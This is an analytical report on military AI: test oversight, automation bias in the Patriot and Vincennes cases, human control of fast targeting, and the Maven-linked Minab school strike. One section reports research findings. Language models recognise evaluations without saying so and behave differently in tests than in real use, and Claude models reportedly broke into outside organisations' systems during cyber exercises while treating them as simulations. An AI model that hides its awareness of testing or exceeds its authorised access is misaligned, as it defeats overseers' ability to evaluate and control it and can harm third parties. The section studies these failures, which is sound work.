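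GAO describes a risk but has not identified a faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts. It also credits the reorganisation with streamlining some processes. Much of its evidence comes from the office's own staff, who have an interest in its size. But their opinion does not affect the staffing ratio, which fell from about one civilian post for every two programmes to about one for every four.

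People outside government now have much less test evidence on whether a weapon deserves its users' confidence. On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports to a network that requires a military access card. According to the Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the Pentagon said it did this because adversaries could use AI to assemble scattered facts into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities. The worry is reasonable, since AI does make that easy. But the law requires the office to publish the annual reports it sends to Congress, and they were one of the public's two main sources of unclassified information about major weapons programmes.

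Other plans would expand testing capacity. A House Armed Services Committee draft for fiscal 2027, which is not law, would create a central register of test facilities across the country and authorise regional test hubs. The White House memorandum calls for a roadmap that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. In a separate review of weapon testing, GAO recommended involving testers earlier and testing repeatedly during development, using digital twins, which are virtual copies of a physical system. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations. Simulation could supply some of the trials that live firing cannot, but GAO warned in January 2026 that the Navy had no cohesive plan to fund the digital test tools it says it needs. Ranges and simulators also produce only data, and the office that independently judges whether the data are good enough has lost most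 of its posts.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

A target classifier processes an image the same way in a test as in combat. General-purpose language models, which armed forces and intelligence agencies are also adopting, may not treat tests and real use alike. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let people monitor such models are weakening. In the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

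Models do not always say when they suspect they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier testing by the institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in a safety test and in similar real work for users of OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, though one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) puts the gap at between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of it. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they worked out that the test was about heeding warnings, but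 in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting planted instructions. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, and the study covered only six models, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other systems. Still, the result is evidence that a test score can understate how safely a model behaves in real use, as well as overstate it.

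In 2026 some models also made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as simulated ones. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic at first suggested that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation, but in September it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. One model stopped once it realised that its surroundings were real. Anthropic reran parts of the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

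Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misconduct this severe. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is less reassuring for a military cyber command, which might give the model that instruction.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a separate incident with the same model during the British institute's own tests. They found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that testers count bad conduct as important evidence even when the model describes the setting as a simulation in its reasoning.

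Good conduct in a test may not predict good conduct in use. The rule of three assumes that trials resemble use, so if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, trials without failures bound only its failure rate in tests, however many are run. More realistic tests help for a while, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A force can collect better evidence by running a model on live data alongside its staff and recording its outputs without acting on them. This keeps the conditions real, but it cannot show what would happen if the model had the authority to act.

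Armed forces rehearse on the equipment they fight with, so a model in a headquarters would routinely see signs of simulation mixed with signs of reality. Its testers would need to know what it does when it cannot tell an exercise from a war. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model in a cybersecurity exercise that mixed such signs and had no intended solution within its scope.

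## Do military users trust automated advice too much or too little?

A human check on a machine is worthwhile only if the checker catches enough wrong outputs without rejecting too many right ones, and both depend on how people treat the machine's advice. In 1997 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two ways people get this wrong. Misuse is relying on automation more than is warranted, as the Royal Majesty's crew did with their faulty navigation system. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, as the paper-mill operators did when they rejected their automated controllers.

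Researchers who study advice similarly distinguish automation bias from algorithm aversion. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or missing something because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is right or more reliable than one's own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) used the term for their finding that people who see an algorithm and a human forecaster make the same mistake lose confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human.

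Calibrated trust avoids both errors, but an operator whose trust matches a system's average performance can still trust it too much or too little in particular cases. Lee and See's 2004 review therefore argued that trust should also change when the system's capability changes, and should apply to particular functions and situations rather than to the system as a whole. The image classifier that was 98% accurate overall was only 84.5% accurate on hazy images, so an operator who puts 98% confidence in every output trusts it slightly too little in clear weather and far too much in haze.

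### Why good systems encourage automation bias

The more accurate a system is, the fewer chances its users have to learn where it fails. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A likely reason is that varying accuracy keeps reminding users that errors happen. When only one output in a hundred is wrong, a user can finish a shift without seeing an error, and every check takes effort.

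More automation bias does not always mean more harm. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch half of the errors, so 5% of its outputs are uncaught errors. If engineers cut the error rate to 1% and users then stop catching errors, the uncaught rate falls to 1%. The new system is safer than the old one, but a planner who assumed users would still catch half of the errors would expect a rate of 0.5%. If an enemy's new camouflage then pushes the error rate back to 10% and users still catch nothing, the uncaught rate rises to 10%, twice that of the old system.

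### A little knowledge of AI

Knowledge of the technology might protect people from this, but the effect does not seem steady. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia (only city dwellers in the last two). Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

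People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Automation bias was higher among those who knew a little and lower again among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding. If individuals follow the same pattern as they learn, a short introductory course could leave recruits more prone to automation bias than before. The evidence about experts is weaker, because only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both of the study's quiz questions about AI correctly.

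### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, all of whom were due to become Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer and, in most rounds, received advice. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and the instructions described it as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right. They measured bias using only the five easier rounds, in which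 participants could see enough to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Civilians | Rounds counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| "Rejected" right AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | The same |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% | Only easier rounds with wrong AI advice (870 for both groups together) |

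The percentages in the bottom row are about twice those in the top row because they exclude rounds where the advice was right. About half of the advice was wrong, so the cadets made their 20 errors in roughly 258 rounds with wrong advice, a rate of 7.8%. The same calculation gives 18% for the civilians. Both rates are close to the adjusted figures, so adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI changed little. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

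The rejection figures are weak support for Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice. The study counts people as following advice only if they switch to it, so it apparently counts someone who started with the right answer and kept it as rejecting right advice. The totals support this reading. If half of the advice was right, 229 rejections would mean that cadets refused right advice almost nine times in ten. It is far more likely that most of them already agreed with it, since they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

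### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their best evidence is that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well-tested as for one described as still in testing, whereas the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference to the cadets. Someone with calibrated trust should likewise give weight to evidence of reliability and not to the kind of adviser.

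The gap between the groups may have other explanations, such as the cadets' greater skill at the task. The civilians identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The gap remained when the statistical model accounted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

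The surveys were also three years apart, with the civilians answering in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. That seems less convincing for university-educated people under 26 than for the general public. However, in Kahn and colleagues' model, a person's background in AI did not predict errors. This is evidence against the idea that three more years of exposure to AI produced the difference, and equally against the idea that lessons about AI did.

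West Point also selects its students, 55% of those invited did not complete the survey, and nobody tested the cadets before their training began. A stronger study would randomly assign some cadets to a course on automated advice and compare them with cadets who had not yet taken it. Even then, this task could reveal only errors of commission, because no round required participants to notice something without a prompt from the machine. A sentry or radar operator is likely to fail by missing something in that situation.

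### Experiments with officers and serving personnel

Cadets have little experience of command, so studies of more senior people are useful, though they measure different things. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about their trust in hypothetical AI technologies. Each officer saw nine versions, with features such as precision, autonomy and civilian deaths varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Trust averaged 0.68 when people and the machine shared control, 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous, and 0.47 for systems that put the most civilians at risk. Whether an adversary such as China had adopted the technology made no difference.

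Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that service members defer uncritically to machines. But the officers were describing their attitudes, which can differ from their behaviour, and no machine gave them bad advice to accept or refuse. In an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko warned that officers may approve systems they say they do not trust. Lushenko also presents the 2026 paper's results as evidence about strategic decisions, although the officers were judging a new technology used by Army forces in a large war.

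In a 2024 Australian experiment, 81 trainee officers acted as gunners protecting a reconnaissance team (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each watched 12 short clips of a stranger approaching and was allowed to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those that object-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees chose correctly.

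The trainees did need help. Read as an ordinary logit model, the published estimates imply that in the sharper version of one set of clips, trainees made the correct decision about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger carried a camera. An accurate "camera" label could have prevented many of the mistaken shots. The trainees may have ignored the labels because the experimenters had warned them that some were wrong. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

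*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, is the largest study of military personnel, and it found no automation bias. Many legal scholars had assumed that officers would simply approve whatever targets a machine proposed. The researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting system to test this. According to the abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments. They approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially when many bystanders were likely to die, as Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

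They call the gap algorithm aversion, but preferring human intelligence is a mistake only if the software is at least as reliable. An officer who doubts a machine's estimate of civilian deaths may be right to do so. The effect of added detail is also ambiguous. According to the abstract, it prompts more thoughtful evaluation, but an explanation can make a wrong recommendation more persuasive as well as a right one. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which both simplistic and mentally demanding explanations encouraged misplaced trust. Shereshevsky himself urges caution about a single study.

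All three experiments on advice suggest that military users are cautious about it, but the experimental conditions favoured caution. Participants knew they were being studied, and they used the system for only minutes, so they didn't have time to become less attentive after a long run of good advice. The cadets and the Australian trainees could also compare the advice with a picture in front of them. An air-defence crew, by contrast, may spend years with one system, and they see an approaching aircraft mainly as a symbol the system has drawn.

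### Patriot, 2003

The Patriot system defends against missiles as well as aircraft. In the Iraq shootings that Clark and McLemore cite, it hit the British Tornado returning to Kuwait and the US Navy F/A-18 ten days later. Between those two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

The British defence ministry's inquiry into the Tornado found faults on several sides. The aircraft's identification transponder was not working. The Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, using criteria too broad for the threats present in Iraq. The Patriot crew believed the missile was heading towards them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused much more on recognising generic threats than on recognising false alarms.

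The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that the board blamed the shootings on a chain of failures, "some human and some machine". The board criticised the displays, the software and the Army's operating philosophy. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to respond, and critics said the training favoured rote drills over judgement.

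According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode in some of the incidents, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified aircraft. This corrects the earlier account by Clark and McLemore, in which the Army was running the batteries in an automated mode. Requiring a person's approval would not have been enough in those cases, because the approver also needed a reason to doubt the screen.

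Patriot crews had good reason to doubt missile warnings, because friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If, for illustration, the software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong, even though it classified about 99.99% of friendly flights correctly. A crew that knew the classifier's accuracy, but not how rare missiles were compared with friendly aircraft, would trust its warnings far too much.

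Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita think that Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War added to the crews' confidence, but that success was doubtful. In 1992 GAO found the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of the engagements. At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, a Patriot battery's tracking drifted during many hours of continuous operation, and the battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers.

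The Dhahran case also shows why users should not get all the blame. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, points out that specialists knew about the fault and had already written a software patch, but had not given it priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding traces the accident to poor contact between the Army's users and the contractors, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army would not have prevented it. Similarly, a more sceptical crew might have held their fire on the Tornado, but better classification criteria would have prevented the system from identifying it as a missile.

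### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, the US Navy's system for tracking and engaging aircraft and missiles. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that algorithm aversion can cause deaths. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification.

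The Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of that. Aegis recorded the aircraft's course, speed and altitude correctly, and its tapes show a steady climb. They also show that the airliner's transponder was sending a code in a mode that civil aircraft use, though military aircraft can use it too. But Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking and did not classify this one as civilian, so the crew had to decide what it was.

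The crew then got two important facts wrong. One operator reported a military transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner had sent no such code, and the investigators thought he had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport Flight 655 had just left. As the airliner came closer, a crew member also wrongly reported that it was descending, which suggested an attack. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from small consoles and work out whether it was rising or falling.

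Fogarty concluded that stress and an expectation of attack had led men to distort the data without realising it. He also judged that the captain might not have fired if he had used only the information from Aegis, so relying more on the system might well have saved the passengers. But the captain trusted what his crew told him, and they had misread their instruments. Nobody on the ship seems to have seen the right answer and refused to believe it. The earlier paper by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita matches the record better on this point, since it says that the crew did not seem to recognise the information.

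This makes Vincennes better evidence about displays than about aversion to algorithms. It also complicates the common generalisation, found in a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that people under stress tend to over-trust a machine's recommendations. The Vincennes crew had measurements but no recommendation, and under stress they interpreted the measurements according to what they feared.

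### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Petrov's is the best-known case of a person rightly doubting a military machine, but it is also the least documented. No Soviet inquiry into it appears to be public, and the story depends mainly on Petrov's interviews and the recollections of his former commander, General Yury Votintsev, who revealed it in the 1990s.

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow. The satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more, with the highest level of confidence. Petrov's job was to pass a warning up the chain of command, but he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. According to later explanations, the cause was sunlight reflected from high clouds into the satellites' sensors.

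Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Another group of operators told him they had registered nothing. He had also worked on the system as an engineer and knew it was new and unfinished. He told interviewers he had never been certain and put the odds at about even.

The odds were probably better than that. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and the satellites raised a false alarm once in 1,000 nights. Even if they never missed a real attack, false alarms would outnumber true ones by 100 to 1. These numbers are invented, but when an event is rare enough, most warnings of it are false, even if the sensor works well. The same reasoning applies to Patriot.

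Petrov's doubt was not algorithm aversion, since he had evidence from outside the machine and knew its weaknesses. His example is therefore little reassurance to a force that gives its officers neither. He told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were all professional soldiers, trained to give and obey orders, and that things might have gone differently with one of them on duty. His decision was also risky, because if the attack had been real, his report would have lost the Soviet leadership some of the few minutes it had to respond.

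### How the US Army and Navy run similar systems

Patriot and Aegis allow a rough comparison of how organisations affect trust in automation, because the two systems have similar capabilities. Both can leave identification to the crew, or identify aircraft automatically and recommend targets. Both can also fire automatically at threats that meet set criteria, unless someone stops them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that the Army built a bias towards the machine into its use of Patriot, while the Navy built a bias towards people into its use of Aegis.

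| | Patriot (Army, up to 2003) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Automatic engagement as the default | Several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and can do so even in an autonomous mode |
| Training | Criticised for rote drills | A 1991 manual warned that identification equipment might be faulty and made the crew responsible |
| Main accident | The crews accepted wrong classifications | The crew misread correct data |

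The comparison suggests that doctrine and training shape reliance at least as much as the technology does. That fits the West Point result, where cadets cared more about an adviser's testing than about whether it was a machine. But the two services also face different problems. The Army wrote its default for ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for much discussion, and the crews mistakenly treated aircraft the same way. A handful of accidents also cannot show which approach fails less often, because nobody has compared them with the many times each approach worked.

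Distrusting a machine does not necessarily make a crew slower to shoot. The Navy's 1991 manual warned sailors that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning. But if time was short and no correct reply came, they still had to assume that the contact was an enemy, so the aircraft bore the risk of an equipment fault.

The Navy's approach also risks too little reliance on automation. Montgomery describes a fictional destroyer in the South China Sea whose captain has set Aegis to wait for an operator's permission, as is normal in peacetime. Supersonic missiles sink the ship because the people in the loop react too slowly. This form of disuse would be hard to detect beforehand because waiting for permission seems prudent in peacetime.

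A military force cannot learn from accident reports whether its crews trust automated advice too much or too little, because the reports record only the cases that ended badly. It could test this by inserting false tracks into exercises and counting how often crews accept them and how often they dismiss real ones. The false tracks would have to be rare, and the crews would have to be used to a system that is nearly always right. Otherwise, the exercise would measure how alert crews are when they expect to be tricked.

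## Can people control a system that works faster than they do?

A crew can trust its equipment exactly as much as the equipment deserves and still be unable to control it. To correct or stop a system in time, its supervisor needs five things:

- **Information:** an accurate and current picture of what the system is doing and to whom. A display can give a building's position to the metre while the record behind it is years out of date.
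- **Understanding:** knowledge of what the system checks, what it leaves unchecked and when it tends to fail. Users lose this when an update changes the software, or when they credit it with a function it never had.
- **Time:** long enough to look, decide and act before the harm is done.
- **Authority:** the power to say no in practice as well as on paper. An officer who must justify every refusal to an impatient commander has less of it than the rules suggest.
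- **A working link:** a way for the decision to reach the machine. Jamming can cut the link, and some weapons have no receiver at all.

People lose control if any one of these five conditions fails. If each held 95% of the time (an invented figure) and they failed independently, all five would hold only about 77% of the time. In war they tend to fail together, because an attack that shortens the time available also fills operators' screens and often comes with jamming.

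### Ten seconds to decide

In a hypothetical case, a ship's radar first detects a missile 25 km away. The missile flies at 1 km per second, so it will hit in 25 seconds. If the ship's interceptor flies at the same speed and has to meet the missile at least 5 km from the ship, it must launch within 15 seconds of detection. If the radar needs five of those seconds to establish a track, a person has ten seconds to read the screen and decide whether to fire.

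The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado jet had about a minute to act. That was hardly enough time to discover that the information on their screen was wrong, and they fired without realizing it.

Suppose a ship's crew has ten seconds to decide whether to fire at an apparent missile. If they don't decide in time, the outcome depends on the system's default. A system with a human in the loop doesn't fire without approval, so a missile may hit the ship. With a human on the loop, the system fires unless someone stops it, and the target may turn out to be an airliner. Somebody has to choose between these risks beforehand. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, note that Patriot and Aegis engage aircraft and missiles automatically only when their operators have activated that mode. A captain may have an hour to check whether airliners use the area before activating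 it, so people can exercise most of their judgement before the missile appears.

### Minutes per target

Headquarters that choose targets have hours or days to do so, but a large number of targets can use up that time too. Keeping ten reviewers on duty at all times provides 14,400 minutes of review a day. The figures below are again illustrative.

| Targets per day | Time per target with ten reviewers | Reviewers on duty if each target gets an hour |
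|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 42 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 minutes | 417 |

A force can keep its checks thorough by adding people, but much of the appeal of targeting software is that it needs fewer of them. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that US Army leaders hope to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. A cell of 20 people, each deciding alone, would have 72 seconds per decision. If two people had to examine each target, they would each have 36 seconds.

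Reviewers could divide their time unequally, checking a tank in open desert quickly and spending an hour on a building in a town. As with the hazy images in the earlier example, this works only if someone can tell in advance which cases are doubtful.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The main American tool for this work is Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of a Pentagon project founded in 2017. The system puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and intelligence reports on a single map. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user can check the label, compare the aircraft or missiles within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, and then order the attack in the same program.

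Probasco found that in exercises run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. This comparison measures efficiency, not how often either cell picked a wrong target, and the exercises used practice targets with no real civilians present. The exercises did give soldiers some of the understanding they need to control the system. They noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it.

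Automation can speed up work without reducing the time people spend on analysis. In an interview quoted by CSIS, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said his staff used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. At that ratio, an hour's work on a target included less than two minutes of analysis, so software that did all the collecting could cut the hour to about two minutes without reducing the analysis. But collecting data by hand may also have helped catch errors, because an analyst who looks up the same building in several systems can notice when their records conflict.

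The United States used Maven heavily in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. It helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase on what had been possible before. Officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons for them. By 11 March the number of targets hit had passed 5,500. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), which covers the Middle East, said then that AI could cut tasks from hours or days to seconds. DefenseScoop also quotes him as saying that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

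Commanders in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* distinguish between supporting and controlling the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it. That distinction is harder to maintain when software ranks thousands of objects and people examine only the top of the list. They can reject any object they see there, but the ranking has already determined which objects they see.

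### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March. In October its officials were planning to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what the public knows about the findings comes from officials involved in the investigation, who spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

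In their account, the mistake began with an old record. The school stood on land that had been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. Commercial satellite images indicate that by 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. Staff therefore entered the site into Maven as a Guard facility, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day.

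The officials describe a combination of failures. The White House wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time for planning, and staff used Maven to prepare target lists in minutes instead of the hours it had once taken. Hegseth had cut most of the staff who assess the risk to civilians, leaving one of ten at Centcom, and no such specialist reviewed the site. These reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have prompted a warning.

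The officials also blame over-reliance on AI, meaning that some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. No published finding attributes the choice of the school to an error by an AI model.

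Other reports disagree about the warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, and the article adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. The remedy depends on what happened, because staff who never received a warning needed better data or software, while staff who overrode one needed more time, or commanders willing to let a target wait.

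United Nations investigators were harsher, concluding that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence".

In all of these accounts, people approved the attacks, but they lacked current information, and some misunderstood what their software did. Another approver reading the same file would probably have approved the attack too. Reviewers would not have set the site aside for a longer look, because its record showed no sign of doubt.

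Software could supply some of the missing information. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some. But once staff have such a function, they have more reason to assume that a record with no flags is sound.

### The dispute over Lavender

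In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported allegations by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, an Israeli system used in the war in Gaza. They said that Lavender marked people as suspected militants and that officers approved attacks on them with little checking. One source described spending about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male, according to a summary of the report by Longreads (2024). The army allegedly knew that about 10% of the markings were errors. The list reportedly held as many as 37,000 people at one point, according to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' accounts.

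If all these figures were right, one person could have checked the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If the error rate was the same throughout the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Confirming that a target was male could have removed women listed by mistake, but not men with only a loose connection to a militant group, another kind of error the report described.

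The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. In its reply to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. In a longer statement, IDF (2024), updated in October 2026, it said that being in the database is not enough to make someone a target. An analyst must assess the intelligence independently and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, according to the statement, before an operational commander decides whether to strike.

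The IDF also has some outside support on the narrow question of the 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, judge that the early reports of checks lasting seconds were likely incorrect. They also judge that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. If so, the most important decision was the choice of a confidence threshold, which somebody made once for a great many people. The Post also described a fierce debate at the top of the IDF about the quality of intelligence gathered by AI and the scrutiny it received.

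Part of the dispute persists because the IDF describes its rules while the officers described what they did, and both accounts could be accurate. Knowing how long analysts spent on each target and what share of suggestions they rejected would settle much of the argument, but the military has published neither figure. There is less disagreement about speed in general. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the IDF's AI tools served speed more than accuracy.

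### From approving to monitoring

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 foresees AI starting actions while people monitor them. Bloomberg reports that the doctrine also tells forces to avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and notes that algorithms can take in far more intelligence than people can, and far faster. An appendix adds that automation is no replacement for human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for the effects of their operations and for obeying the laws of war, whatever tools they use.

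The speed that prompts the warning also makes oversight difficult, and changing from approval to monitoring would hide the difficulty. When every target needs a person's approval, overworked reviewers fall behind and unapproved targets pile up, so the headquarters can see that it has too few people. Under monitoring, an action that nobody examined goes ahead, and it may look the same in the records as one that a supervisor examined and rightly let pass. A force that makes this change would need to log what its supervisors examined.

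The Pentagon says that people still make every decision. An official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That could be entirely true of the Minab strike, regardless of what the person who made the decision knew.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, argues that on-the-loop oversight fails under realistic conditions. That seems plausible for a headquarters watching hundreds of actions an hour, but the claim is too sweeping to apply to a ship's crew that watches one gun and can switch it off after a first mistake.

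### Limits set before launch

In Ukraine, the link between operator and drone is the condition for control that fails most often. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, but the cable can snag and its length limits the drone's range. Others finish the attack alone after the operator has marked a target. The earlier the link fails, the longer the drone must act on an old instruction, and the more its users have to decide before launch. Because they cannot supervise the attack after the link fails, they restrict in advance what the drone may do.

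Four kinds of limit are available, each with its own weakness.

| Limit | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The weapon may attack only inside a zone marked on its map | Jamming or false satellite signals mislead it about where it is |
| Duration | The weapon may attack only for a set period after launch or loss of link | Civilians or friendly troops arrive within the period |
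| Target type | The weapon may attack only certain objects, such as tanks or active radars | A decoy, a misidentified vehicle or a friendly tank fits the description |
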